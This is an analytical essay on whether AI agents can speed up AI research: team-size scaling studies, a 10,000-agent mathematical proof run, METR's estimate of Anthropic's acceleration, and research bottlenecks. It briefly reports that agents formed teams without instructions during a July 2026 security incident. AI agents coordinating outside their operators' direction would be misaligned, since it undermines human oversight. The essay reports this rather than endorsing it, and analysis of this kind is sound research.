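Frederick Brooks managed development of the operating system for IBM's System/360 computers in the 1960s. The project ran late even though IBM kept adding programmers. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), Brooks concluded that adding people to a late software project makes it later. He called this rule, now known as Brooks's law, an outrageous oversimplification.

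Brooks illustrated this with three programmers who have four months to do twelve person-months of work. The first quarter of the job takes them two months instead of one, so nine person-months of work remain with two months to go. Their manager hires two more people, and one of the original three spends the third month training them. The other two do two person-months of work, which leaves seven, but five people can do only five in the final month. On these figures, hiring them saves two or three weeks, but Brooks thought that dividing the job up again and testing the result would take up the time saved.

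Communication also takes more time in a larger group. Among n people there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so ten people form 45 pairs, a hundred form 4,950 and ten thousand form about 50 million. If everyone had to communicate with everyone else, a project that grew tenfold would need roughly a hundred times as much communication. Some work cannot be divided at all. Brooks's example was pregnancy, which takes nine months however many women are assigned to it.

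Hierarchy greatly reduces the number of links between people. Suppose 10,000 people work in groups of ten, the leaders of these groups form groups of ten themselves, and so on up to a single group at the top. If people talk only within their groups, there are about 50,000 links, compared with 50 million if everyone talks to everyone else. But a result may have to be passed on seven times to get from one researcher to another. If each handover loses a tenth of the detail, less than half of it arrives.

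Dividing a product into modules reduces how much people need to tell each other. The programmers who write an operating system's printer software do not need to know how the system stores files, provided everyone follows agreed rules about how the parts connect. But somebody has to understand the finished product well enough to write those rules in advance. Doing so is harder in research, where one result can change what all the other tasks should be.

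### What larger teams of scientists produce

Scientists increasingly work in teams. In *The Increasing Dominance of Teams in Production of Knowledge* (2007), Stefan Wuchty, Benjamin Jones and Brian Uzzi studied 19.9 million papers and 2.1 million patents. The average paper in science and engineering had 1.9 authors in 1955 and 3.5 in 2000. By the end of the period, a team's paper was 6.3 times as likely as a single author's to receive at least a thousand citations. Teamwork may not explain all of this difference, because promising projects also attract more people and money.

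Jones offered an explanation for the trend in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009). As knowledge accumulates, newcomers have to study for longer or specialise more narrowly, and narrow specialists need partners. In American patent data, each decade added more than half a year to inventors' age at their first patent and about 17% to the number of inventors per patent. On this account, larger teams are partly a sign that ideas are getting harder to find.

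The need to combine expertise is a much weaker reason for teamwork among AI agents than among human researchers. Every copy of a model has learned from the literature of both chemistry and statistics, so a copy working on chemistry does not need another copy's help with statistics in the way that a human chemist needs a statistician. A team of agents is worth its cost only if it has other benefits, such as saving time, trying more approaches or catching errors.

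Large teams also seem to produce less disruptive work than small ones. Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans examined more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (2019). They counted a paper as disruptive if later papers cited it without also citing the work it had built on. As team size rose from one to fifty, the ranking for disruption fell by about 70 percentiles for papers, 50 for software and 30 for patents. The measure is sensitive to citation habits. A paper with a long reference list can score as less disruptive because later authors have more chances to cite one of its references too.

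A team's structure matters as well as its size. Fengli Xu, Wu and Evans, in *Flat teams drive scientific innovation* (2022), used authors' statements about who did what on nearly 90,000 papers to estimate, for 16 million papers, what share of the team had helped lead the work. Hierarchical teams, where few members led, produced less novel research and more often developed existing ideas. The same person also tended to do more disruptive work in a flat team than in a hierarchical one of the same size. This could be partly because people choose a hierarchy when they already know what they want to build, such as a particle detector. But if hierarchy itself discourages new ideas, the usual way of making a large team manageable also makes it less innovative, an effect that a count of links leaves out.

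The disadvantage of large teams may be small for an AI company in the short run. If Genewein and colleagues are right that most gains in AI efficiency come from many small changes, much of the work suits large teams. The disadvantage would matter more if further progress depended on replacing the current approach.

### When a team of agents beats a single agent

It is much easier to separate the effects of teamwork from those of money and talent in experiments with AI agents than in experiments with scientists. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In "independent" teams, the agents never communicated and their answers were joined together. In "centralised" teams, a coordinating agent divided the work and checked the results. In "decentralised"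 teams, the agents debated as equals, and "hybrid" teams combined a coordinator with direct discussion. Each team had the same tools and the same total computing budget as a single agent, so any gain had to come from working together.

The changes in the table are relative to the single agent's success rate.

| Task | Single agent succeeds | Best team structure | Worst team structure |
|---|---|---|---|
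| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line computer tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Making objects in the game Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

On average, teams did about as well as single agents. They did best in financial analysis because one agent could read regulatory news while another studied a company's filings and a third looked at its operations. In Minecraft, each step depends on the one before. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A centralised team split these steps among three agents, although only the crafting needed an agent of its own.

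With a fixed budget, every message also leaves less for reasoning. Centralised teams took nearly four times as many turns as single agents. Teams tended to do worse than a single agent when that agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time on its own. This was the most statistically robust finding. In a smaller test with up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best in teams of seven, while the more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro gained little from teams larger than five.

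Teams whose members checked each other's work made about 23% fewer factual errors than single agents, while independent teams made about 5% more. A test of 13 mixed teams on web research gave little support for combining different models to reduce shared blind spots further. Mixing made centralised teams substantially worse than teams made up only of the stronger model, and it helped decentralised teams only slightly.

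These results may not apply to long research projects. The average budget was only 4,800 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), or roughly 3,600 words. That leaves a team little room for discussion, whereas a good plan might save a team working for a week many times the effort of making it.

The models in the study had also learned to work mainly by themselves. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, Noam Brown, who works on multi-agent AI at OpenAI, explained that earlier reasoning models had trained alone, so messages from other agents disrupted their work. OpenAI now trains some models alongside other agents, gives them tools for sending messages and encourages them to reach goals together. Brown called this very difficult, and said that earlier attempts to make agents cooperate had given them too much guidance.

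Newer models do benefit from teams on tasks they already do well. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 84.3% alone and 88.5% as a team, while Claude Mythos 5 went from 88.0% to 93.3%, cutting its errors by nearly half (R&D World, 2026). Both models scored far above 45%, the level at which teams stopped helping in the earlier experiments. The gain could come from better teamwork or from extra computing power, because adding an agent usually adds computing power too.

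A September 2026 paper by researchers at Microsoft and the University of California, Berkeley, comes closer to separating the two. According to Understanding AI, teams scored higher on some benchmarks even when single agents had plenty of time and resources, and on one task, only a team finished. Teams helped most on long tasks where agents could check their progress. Much of AI research fits that description, but the paper covers only a few tasks.

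Building a C compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a computer, is a task of this kind. Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic had 16 Claude agents write a compiler of about 100,000 lines for roughly $20,000 (BestHub, *Claude Opus 4.6 Unveils 'Swarm' Agent Teams*). Carlini explains in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026) that the work was easy to share while hundreds of separate tests were failing, because each agent could pick a different one. But compiling Linux was one enormous task, and all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes. Carlini solved this by having an existing compiler handle most of Linux's files, so that each agent could look for bugs in a different part of the rest. His fix is a small example of what Trammell calls parallelisation technology, because it raised the number of useful agents from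 about one back to 16 without making any of them more intelligent.

### Faster answers or harder problems

A larger team could solve the same problems sooner, or solve problems that a smaller team never could. Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5, as Understanding AI describes them, suggest that most of the benefit is speed. After two hours, 100 agents were far ahead of teams of 10 or 30, but the smaller teams caught up when they had more time. The largest improvement came with the increase from one agent to ten.

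In an October 2026 review of such evidence, Naam concludes that parallel agents add a lot of speed but surprisingly little ability to solve harder problems. He thinks the difficulty of the problems they can solve grows logarithmically with the number of agents, or more slowly, so going from 100 agents to 1,000 helps no more than going from 10 to 100. If he is right, millions of copies of today's models are unlikely to keep producing breakthroughs that a few hundred could not.

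If research progress followed the same curve, adding more researchers could not by itself cause an intelligence explosion. Suppose the rate of progress rose with the logarithm of the number of agents. Adding 1% more agents to a team of ten would speed up progress by 0.43%, but adding 1% to a team of a million would speed it up by only 0.07%. In the research equation, λ would keep falling towards zero as the workforce grew. By contrast, Naam notes that Alan Chan and colleagues assume in a 2026 paper that doubling research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast. That implies a λ of about 1.4, meaning that researchers become more productive as their number grows.

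Naam also points to OpenAI's use of AI in its own research, where token use per researcher rose 124-fold but each researcher ran only 60% more experiments. Taken at face value, those figures imply a λ of about 0.1, so doubling output would take about a thousand times the input. But the number of experiments also depends on how many chips are available, and some of the tokens may have gone into choosing better experiments or analysing them more carefully. The figures are therefore stronger evidence that token use is a poor measure of research than that λ is so low.

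More fundamentally, test scores are an imperfect guide to research progress. A test has a fixed set of questions, and the score levels off once the remaining ones are too hard for the model. AI research offers improvements of many sizes and difficulties, and each one can make the next model more capable. If a thousand agents find an improvement in a week that ten would have found in two months, the company can train its next model sooner, and that model may solve problems that no number of its predecessors could. Extra speed leads to more capable models in this way as long as the current model can still find improvements. Naam expects a self-sustaining loop to need conceptual breakthroughs, and if he is right, extra speed would mostly make the easier improvements run out sooner.

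Understanding AI reports an estimate by Ord that measures speed directly. He puts λ between 0.5 and 0.7 for teams of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, about the same as economists' estimates for human teams. At those values, ten agents would work three to five times as fast as one, and a hundred would work 10 to 25 times as fast. For λ + φ to exceed 1, φ would have to be above 0.5 if λ is 0.5, or above 0.3 if λ is 0.7.

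The similarity to human teams makes it more reasonable to apply estimates from human research to AI agents, at least for the team sizes tested. It also weakens the claim that agents are already much better than people at working together. Better training could raise λ, but larger teams may lower it. Brown does not expect large teams of agents to speed up AI research a hundredfold any time soon, though he does not rule out a threefold gain.

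### The Navier–Stokes run

The most impressive result from a large team of agents is the solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company set groups of agents to work on 1 September on all the open Millennium Prize problems and some easier ones. Agents could communicate only within their own group. For Navier–Stokes, OpenAI asked some groups to prove that the equations never break down and others to prove that they can.

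Nearly 100 agents then solved one of the easier problems, on the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, in about 50 hours. OpenAI decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, moved agents over from other problems and gave them the Euler solution to build on. It encouraged different groups to try different approaches, and later used its coding tool Codex to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them to the others. It also switched the agents to a better version of the model partway through. The successful group, which had about 10,000 agents running at once, found the proof about 88 hours after the effort began. Another model took 17 more hours to put the proof into a form that a computer could check.

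The agents sent 2.7 million messages while working on Navier–Stokes, or a few hundred each if they were all in the one large group. If each message had a single recipient, about 95% of the 50 million possible pairs never communicated directly. The agents wrote about 48,000 tokens per message, ten times the whole token budget of a typical trial by Kim and colleagues. So they spent most of their effort thinking or working separately, which is how a very large team can avoid the communication overhead that Brooks described.

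The run shows that 10,000 agents can produce an outstanding result. It doesn't show how much the number of agents contributed, because OpenAI did not run the same model on the same problem with fewer agents. The Euler result can't serve as that comparison, because it was a different, easier problem and the Navier–Stokes agents had its solution to help them. In an interview quoted by Understanding AI, Brown said he had no evidence that 10,000 agents were necessary, and that 1,000 might have done nearly as well. He credited most of the result to the underlying model and would not credit even 10% to the use of many agents.

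If λ for this problem was in Ord's range, the research equation gives a rough idea of how long smaller teams would have taken to find the same proof, assuming they would have found it eventually.

| Agents | Time if λ = 0.5 | Time if λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.7 days | 3.7 days |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 18 days |
| 100 | 37 days | 3 months |
| 1 | 1 year | 6 years |

With λ at 0.5, a team of 1,000 would have used less than a third as much computing power as the team of 10,000. Brown's remark is compatible with the table, because a single agent that takes a year can still find the proof. But even if a large team only saves time, cutting one or six years to four days greatly helps anyone trying to build a better AI before a competitor does.

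Luck could also explain part of the result. If an independent attempt has a 2% chance of finding the key idea, a hundred attempts have an 87% chance of finding it at least once, without any communication between agents. One success is therefore not enough to tell whether the agents coordinated well or just made many attempts. To find out, OpenAI would have to repeat the run several times with different numbers of agents, and with communication switched off in some of the runs.

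Cost is the main reason nobody has done this. OpenAI executives told reporters that the solution cost "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison calculates that the tokens for the whole effort, including the other problems, would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. The Navier–Stokes share would be about $6.5 million.

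In Anthropic's April 2026 experiment on using weak models to supervise stronger ones, nine agents working in parallel did far better than two human researchers. This is good evidence that agents can do some kinds of AI research, but it too leaves open how much the agents gained from working together. Measuring that would require comparing them with a single agent working nine times as long.

### Who organises the agents

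The Navier–Stokes run helped change the mind of Ethan Mollick, who teaches management at the University of Pennsylvania. He had expected people to spend years working out how to organise groups of agents, much as founders build a company. He now says on his blog, One Useful Thing, that he was wrong and that AI can learn to organise work too. During the run, people at OpenAI set the goals, changed direction once and passed the best ideas between groups, but they did not tell the 10,000 agents how to divide up the mathematics. In a security incident in July 2026, OpenAI's agents also formed teams and divided the work without instructions.

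Mollick saw the same thing on a small scale. When he asked Codex for ideas for his next article, it created three agents by itself. When he described in a few sentences teams of brainstormers, researchers and test readers, it created thirteen and managed them with almost no further help.

He argues that much of management exists because organisations are made of people, who have careers to protect and forget to pass on information. Patel makes the same point about fully automated companies, where the month of training in Brooks's example would also disappear. But work that must be done in sequence is still just as hard to speed up, and so is a task like compiling Linux, where every agent runs into the same obstacle.

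Mathematics is also unusually easy to organise. An agent can state a partial result precisely, and others can check it and build on it without knowing how the first agent found it. Mollick says he doesn't know how well self-organising agents would handle the long, unglamorous work that takes up most of an organisation's time. The people at OpenAI made only a few decisions, but these may have mattered a great deal, especially giving groups opposite versions of the problem and moving effort to Navier–Stokes after the Euler result. Mollick's change of mind is well supported for dividing up a clearly stated problem, but less so for deciding which problem the agents should work on.

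### An experiment with growing teams

Trammell proposes a test that gives increasingly large teams the same problem and the same amount of time. He suggests they work on training NanoGPT, a small language model, more efficiently. METR (2026) already used a restricted version of this problem, the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, in its tests of Claude Opus 5.5. So the task and the scoring exist, and the remaining step is to vary the number of agents systematically.

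The fixed period matters because historical data make it hard to separate the losses from parallel work (λ) from the growing difficulty of finding improvements (φ). In a short experiment, all teams start from the same place and have little time to use up the easy improvements.

A larger team will still get further in the same time and so reach harder improvements sooner, which would make λ look lower than it is. Recording how long each team takes to reach the same result would correct for this. According to the research equation, that time is proportional to 1 / (number of agents)^λ, whatever the value of φ. If four times as many agents take half the time, λ is 0.5. If λ falls steadily as teams grow, Naam's pessimism is justified. If adding agents makes no difference above some number, that number is the ceiling in Trammell's model.

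The result would depend on how many chips the agents have for their experiments. If 1,000 agents share the chips that ten agents had, they may spend most of their time waiting, and the test measures the extent to which better thinking can replace more experiments. If chips increase along with agents, the test measures how well the agents divide and combine their work. The first version is closer to the situation of a company planning an intelligence explosion on a fixed stock of chips, but both are worth running.

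Trammell would also like to see how the results change with better coordination tools. If a few months' work on these tools raised the useful team size from 100 to 1,000, parallelisation technology could probably keep up with a fast-growing workforce for some time. If the same work raised it only to 120, a company with a million agents would get little from most of them.

The test's cost would be modest for a large AI company. At the token price and rate of use in the Navier–Stokes run, 10,000 agents cost about $1.8 million a day, and runs with 1,000, 100 and 10 agents would add about a tenth to that. Repeating the series five times to average out luck would cost about $10 million, plus the chips for the experiments. NanoGPT has a clear score and takes little time to train, so the test would probably overestimate how well agents can share work on problems where each experiment takes weeks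 or there is no agreed measure of progress.

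## Can one AI company speed up its own research without the rest of society?

Nobody has yet published an experiment that gives one problem to larger and larger teams of agents, but AI companies have been adding agents to their research staff throughout 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI have released some figures on what followed. These figures are harder to interpret than experimental results, because the companies were also adding people and chips. But they come from real research organisations, where an agent's work may have to wait for a reviewer, a free chip or a decision about which project matters most.

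### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and included about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. The team saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and headcount, staff surveys and some of the company's forecasts. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

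The main estimate in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is that the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At its old pace, Anthropic would have needed about two years to make that year's progress. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If so, Anthropic would be progressing only about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help. Other causes probably mattered more in late 2025, and Xataka's *Anthropic pidió frenar el desarrollo de la IA* mentions increased hiring as one possibility.

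Outsiders cannot see some of the acceleration. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three models that Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026 and had not released when METR reported. Zvi Mowshowitz points out that including the newest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Anthropic's researchers were already using such models, so for at least a few months, the company could use better AI to speed up its research before any customer had adopted it.

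The figure of 1.9 is less certain than its confidence interval suggests. Other ways of analysing the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR says the 1.4 may be because the index understates how good Anthropic's earlier models were, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Naam thinks much of the acceleration was Anthropic catching up with its competitors, which is easier than leading because others have already shown what works.

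OpenAI's figures show a smaller change. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that OpenAI's models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's version of the index. That is only 17% faster than the 14 points a year Epoch AI estimates for leading models since late 2024, even though OpenAI's researchers also rely heavily on agents. The two periods overlap, so the comparison probably understates any recent acceleration.

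New techniques can also raise the pace for a while without a feedback loop. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures in April, and attributed it to reasoning models. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, lists other possibilities, such as an unusually large increase in the computing power used for one model. Such an increase would bring future progress forward, but a company couldn't keep repeating it. METR's finding about training compute counts against this explanation for the year as a whole.

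Benchmarks mostly contain tasks with clear answers, so a different measure would help. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed one based on how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, OpenAI's models barely improved on this measure in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, but have improved a great deal since GPT-5.3. This fits a recent acceleration, although Ord worries that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact.

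Outsiders cannot check METR's most important judgement, the 80%, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not already public. According to Xataka, the missing material includes the breakdown of progress into computing power, data and algorithms, and the analysis of several bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. His concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement. One point in METR's favour is that it had thought a marked acceleration unlikely, since returns to research diminish and progress depends on computing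 power.

The difference between 1.9 and 2 also matters in practice because Anthropic has promised stricter safeguards once AI drives two years of progress in one. In a public report in August, the company called the speed-up from AI significant but still short of twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in a private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. It concluded that the public report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. With an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, the data are too imprecise to determine whether the speed-up had reached twofold.

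### Twelve times the work, twice the progress

Anthropic's staff gave a much higher estimate of their own gains. In informal Slack polls, people using the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

METR regards the polls as very weak evidence. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives two of METR's reasons, that people answered with little effort and that a gain for one person is not the same as a gain for the company. In May, METR (2026) had criticised a survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and noted that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Part of the difficulty is that people now do things they would never have done without AI. A researcher who asks an agent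 for twenty charts when two would have been enough does not learn ten times as much.

OpenAI asked 101 people in its research organisation a question that is harder to answer carelessly: what would they give up for three months to keep their most advanced coding agents? The median answer was 40% of their team or 30% of its computing power. If a team's output is proportional to its size, an answer of 40% implies that 60% of the team with agents would do as much as the whole team without them, so agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. The two companies use different models, and a team might be reluctant to lose colleagues for other reasons, but 1.7 is still much closer than 12 to METR's estimate of company-wide progress.

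Code output lies between these figures. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company said this almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR put the figure into standard economic models of production and found that they all implied coding agents alone make researchers more than twice as productive. His result assumes that a line of code is as useful and as concise as it was before 2025, and some of his colleagues disagree with it.

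Even if the twelvefold figure were accurate, progress might not rise twelvefold. Suppose that 45% of the time needed for an improvement is spent on things AI doesn't speed up, such as a training run. By Amdahl's law, doing everything else 12 times as fast makes the whole process only twice as fast. Losses from parallel work also reduce the gain. With λ at 0.6, twelve times the research input gives 4.4 times the progress, and doubling progress takes only about 3.2 times the input.

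Timing could explain some of the gap too. The poll asked about October 2026, while the 1.9 describes a trend that began a year earlier, when AI was much less help. Research done in October will also not affect benchmark scores until the company has trained a model with it. If this delay matters a lot, scores will start to rise even faster without AI giving researchers any more help than it does now, but we shouldn't expect that acceleration if the staff simply overestimated.

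### What OpenAI's agents finish alone

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete research tasks without human help. From March to October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over as the models improved, so the increase may not come only from better models.

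The rates differ greatly by type of work. The table combines iXBT's account with TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. Some rows are broad categories, and others are specific tasks.

| Type of work | Agents finish without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
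| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run models | 25% |

Agents are best at watching or explaining things and worst at building things that other work depends on, which affects how much they speed up the whole company. An agent that watches a training run all night saves a person from doing it, but the run takes just as long. Better training environments could directly improve the next model, but people still have to step in on about seven in ten of the tasks involved in building them.

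Naam found the gap between benchmarks and real work in data of this kind. At OpenAI, agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks that would take a person about 16 minutes, and at Google the figure is 9 minutes. The OpenAI figure already allows for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools. Estimates based on benchmark scores are more than thirty times as long. Part of the difference arises because METR times skilled programmers who are new to the problem, while the companies' tasks belong to experts who would finish them much sooner.

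The choice of 80% also makes a large difference. Since agents complete 46% of tasks in the two-to-four-hour range, a 50% standard would put the figure at about two hours. Which standard is more useful depends on the consequences of failure. A 50% success rate is very valuable if an agent's mistake is obvious and trying again is quick and easy, but even 80% is poor if the mistake is hidden in code that the whole company uses.

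A researcher with time to rescue five failed tasks a day could hand out six or seven tasks at March's success rate of 23%, and about nine at October's 46%. At 90% the researcher could hand out fifty, and at 95% a hundred. Going from 90% to 95% would therefore add more capacity than doubling the rate from 23% to 46% did. In this way, steady improvement in AI could produce a sudden increase in research. But the researcher must be able to tell which tasks have failed, and TechRadar reports that work which looks complete can contain mistakes that take a lot of correcting. If someone has to check every task, the time spent checking limits how many tasks can be handed out, however rarely the agents fail.

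OpenAI's use of agents has grown far more than its number of experiments. iXBT reports that agent use grew from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour agent workdays for each researcher's day. By mid-October, more than two thirds of researchers were running at least four agents at once, and over a tenth were running at least sixteen. Agents that watch training runs or answer questions use tokens without adding experiments, which partly explains why Naam found a 124-fold rise in tokens but only a 60% rise in experiments. The 60% rise also cannot all be credited to agents, because OpenAI's September report, as summarised in Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), noted that available computing power increased over the same period.

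### The bottleneck moves

OpenAI expects its researchers to spend a growing share of their time on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and expects those tasks to hold back progress more as a result. Anthropic's backlog of unread code is an early example, and it led the company to build an automated reviewer.

Evidence from other companies suggests that review can keep up better than one might fear. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered a doubling of output with AI. Proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. However, reversals are an imperfect sign of quality, because a firm reverses only the mistakes it notices.

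Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads did not rise to match. An AI company improving its own training methods can ignore the downloads, because it only needs the methods for its own use. The gap between activity and releases is harder to dismiss, because the company still has to turn a working program into a change it trusts enough to include in an expensive training run.

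AI has eliminated some slow steps. OpenAI's researchers used to ask colleagues for help with technical faults on an internal channel. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* reports that traffic there has fallen because agents now do much of this work, and that one team has closed its human support sessions. In this case AI has reduced the need for coordination between colleagues.

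How researchers choose what to try has changed much less. iXBT reports that most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra came from people. Researchers working on safety and on the later stages of training credited people with all the main ideas. Those working on the first stage of training had developed some ideas jointly with Codex, and one said Codex had suggested important ones. OpenAI's staff still think they are better than AI at picking promising directions, though one doubted that this would last.

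People have an interest in believing that their own judgement is hard to replace, but other evidence supports the claim. In the evaluation that Salvaggio describes, which was based on unpublished conference papers, agents also chose hypotheses poorly. The graders had written the papers, so they had just worked on the same questions themselves and didn't have to guess how AI might do at research. A chart from Anthropic is also consistent with this. As Naam reads it, AI collaborates on or leads more than 90% of the company's research tasks but completes none of them autonomously.

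The AI researcher Nathan Lambert thinks that AI will keep helping to build better AI, but that much of the potential gain will be lost. He calls this "lossy self-improvement". AI optimises narrow targets well, but a company may have many goals that no single target captures. Adding more agents in parallel helps less and less. Teams inside the company also compete for computing power, and somebody has to decide who gets it.

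Agents could make the competition for chips more intense. Before, a team with a plausible idea needed weeks to prepare an experiment, which limited how many chips it could ask for. Now each researcher can have sixteen agents preparing experiments. If the company has enough chips for 100 experiments a week, 10,000 proposals are no more useful than 1,000 unless someone can tell which are better. In OpenAI's survey, the median researcher would give up 40% of the team to keep the agents, but only 30% of the computing power, which suggests that chips are already scarcer than people.

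An AI manager might allocate chips more fairly than a committee of rival team leaders, but the choice would still be difficult because nobody knows in advance which research will succeed. The manager would also need good judgement about research directions, and there is less evidence that AI has this ability than that it has the others research requires.

Some of the time that agents save goes into work that does not make models more capable. Between January and September, the recorded amount of safety and alignment work at OpenAI rose by 77%, the largest absolute increase of any category of research. The company hired people for this work and moved others to it. So an index of capabilities might not show all of even a large gain in productivity, because the company can use some of that gain to make its models safer.

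### What the company still needs from outside

METR saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress at Anthropic over the next twelve months. It considered algorithms, data, and computing power for training and experiments. METR is not confident in this conclusion, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. Anthropic was also still adding chips and staff, so the study cannot show how long the acceleration would last if it stopped adding them.

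Chips are the outside input most likely to limit an AI company within a year. A company can move chips from serving customers to research, but only once, and it gives up revenue by doing so. Forethought examined two other constraints: the fixed number of chips available for experiments, and the months that training runs take. It concluded that both would slow progress without necessarily preventing an explosion, because better algorithms can reduce the compute and time that experiments and training runs need. If efficiency rises 2.5-fold a year, as Tadepalli estimates, the same chips can run 2.5 times as many experiments of a given quality after a year. That helps much less if every experiment must be nearly as large as the largest models, which keep growing.

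Demand for chips can rise quickly. At OpenAI's public prices, the median researcher used about $1,500 of AI a day in September and $2,400 in October. If use kept growing at that rate for another year, it would be well over $600,000 a day. That growth cannot continue for long without many more chips or much cheaper AI, so the number of agents per researcher will have to grow more slowly.

Electricity is less likely to limit a company within a year, because a data centre already running has its supply. Waits for grid connections and opposition from neighbours can delay new sites, and such opposition has stopped some American projects. These delays matter more from the second year onwards, when the company has filled the sites it started earlier.

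Lack of money is unlikely to stop the leading AI companies in the next year. Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares when it went public in November 2026 (Associated Press, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). But no company can rely on its present investors for ten years. A company that spends $50 billion a year and doubles its spending annually would be spending $51 trillion a year by the end of the decade, more than a third of what the world now produces in a year. It could spend that much only if the economy had grown enormously, which requires many people outside the company to use AI productively.

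How much outside data a company needs depends on what it wants its AI to do. AI can make its own training data in mathematics and much of coding, so the company may need little from anyone else for a year of progress there. To build an AI that runs a hospital or repairs a furnace, the company needs records of people doing those things and chances to practise, which have to come from hospitals and households. A company could therefore speed up its AI research within a year and still lack the data to make its models good at most other work.

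Customers pay for the chips and find faults that the company's own tests miss. A company with enough cash can do without customers for a while, as Anthropic's unreleased models show. For Lifland and colleagues' forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 to come true, the company would have to do so for only about that long. Over ten years, investors would expect revenue from the models, and the company would have to release them or sell what they invent.

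Today the company recruits researchers whom universities have spent years training, and its AI agents lack their judgement more than anything else. If AI acquires that judgement, the company may need fewer researchers even as it needs more chip factories, power stations and builders. Machines for printing advanced chips come from a long chain of specialised suppliers, and improving them has taken decades. Better AI might shorten that time by designing machines or running factories, but the company would first have to persuade the factories' owners to let it try.

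## How fast do discoveries become technology in use?

In 1900, about twenty years after Edison's electric lamp, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove machinery in American factories. Devine (1983) puts their share at about 78% in 1929, 45 years after a factory first used an electric motor. Economists disagree about why such a useful invention took so long to spread. The reason affects how quickly AI, and whatever it invents, could change the world outside the laboratory.

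### Why factories kept their steam engines

A steam-powered factory usually had one large engine that turned a long overhead shaft, with belts running from the shaft to the machines. The machines had to stand where the belts could reach them, the walls had to be strong enough to carry the shafts, and a change in one department could stop the whole plant. Paul David (1990), in *The Dynamo and the Computer*, argued that owners were slow to electrify largely because these factories still worked and replacing them was not profitable.

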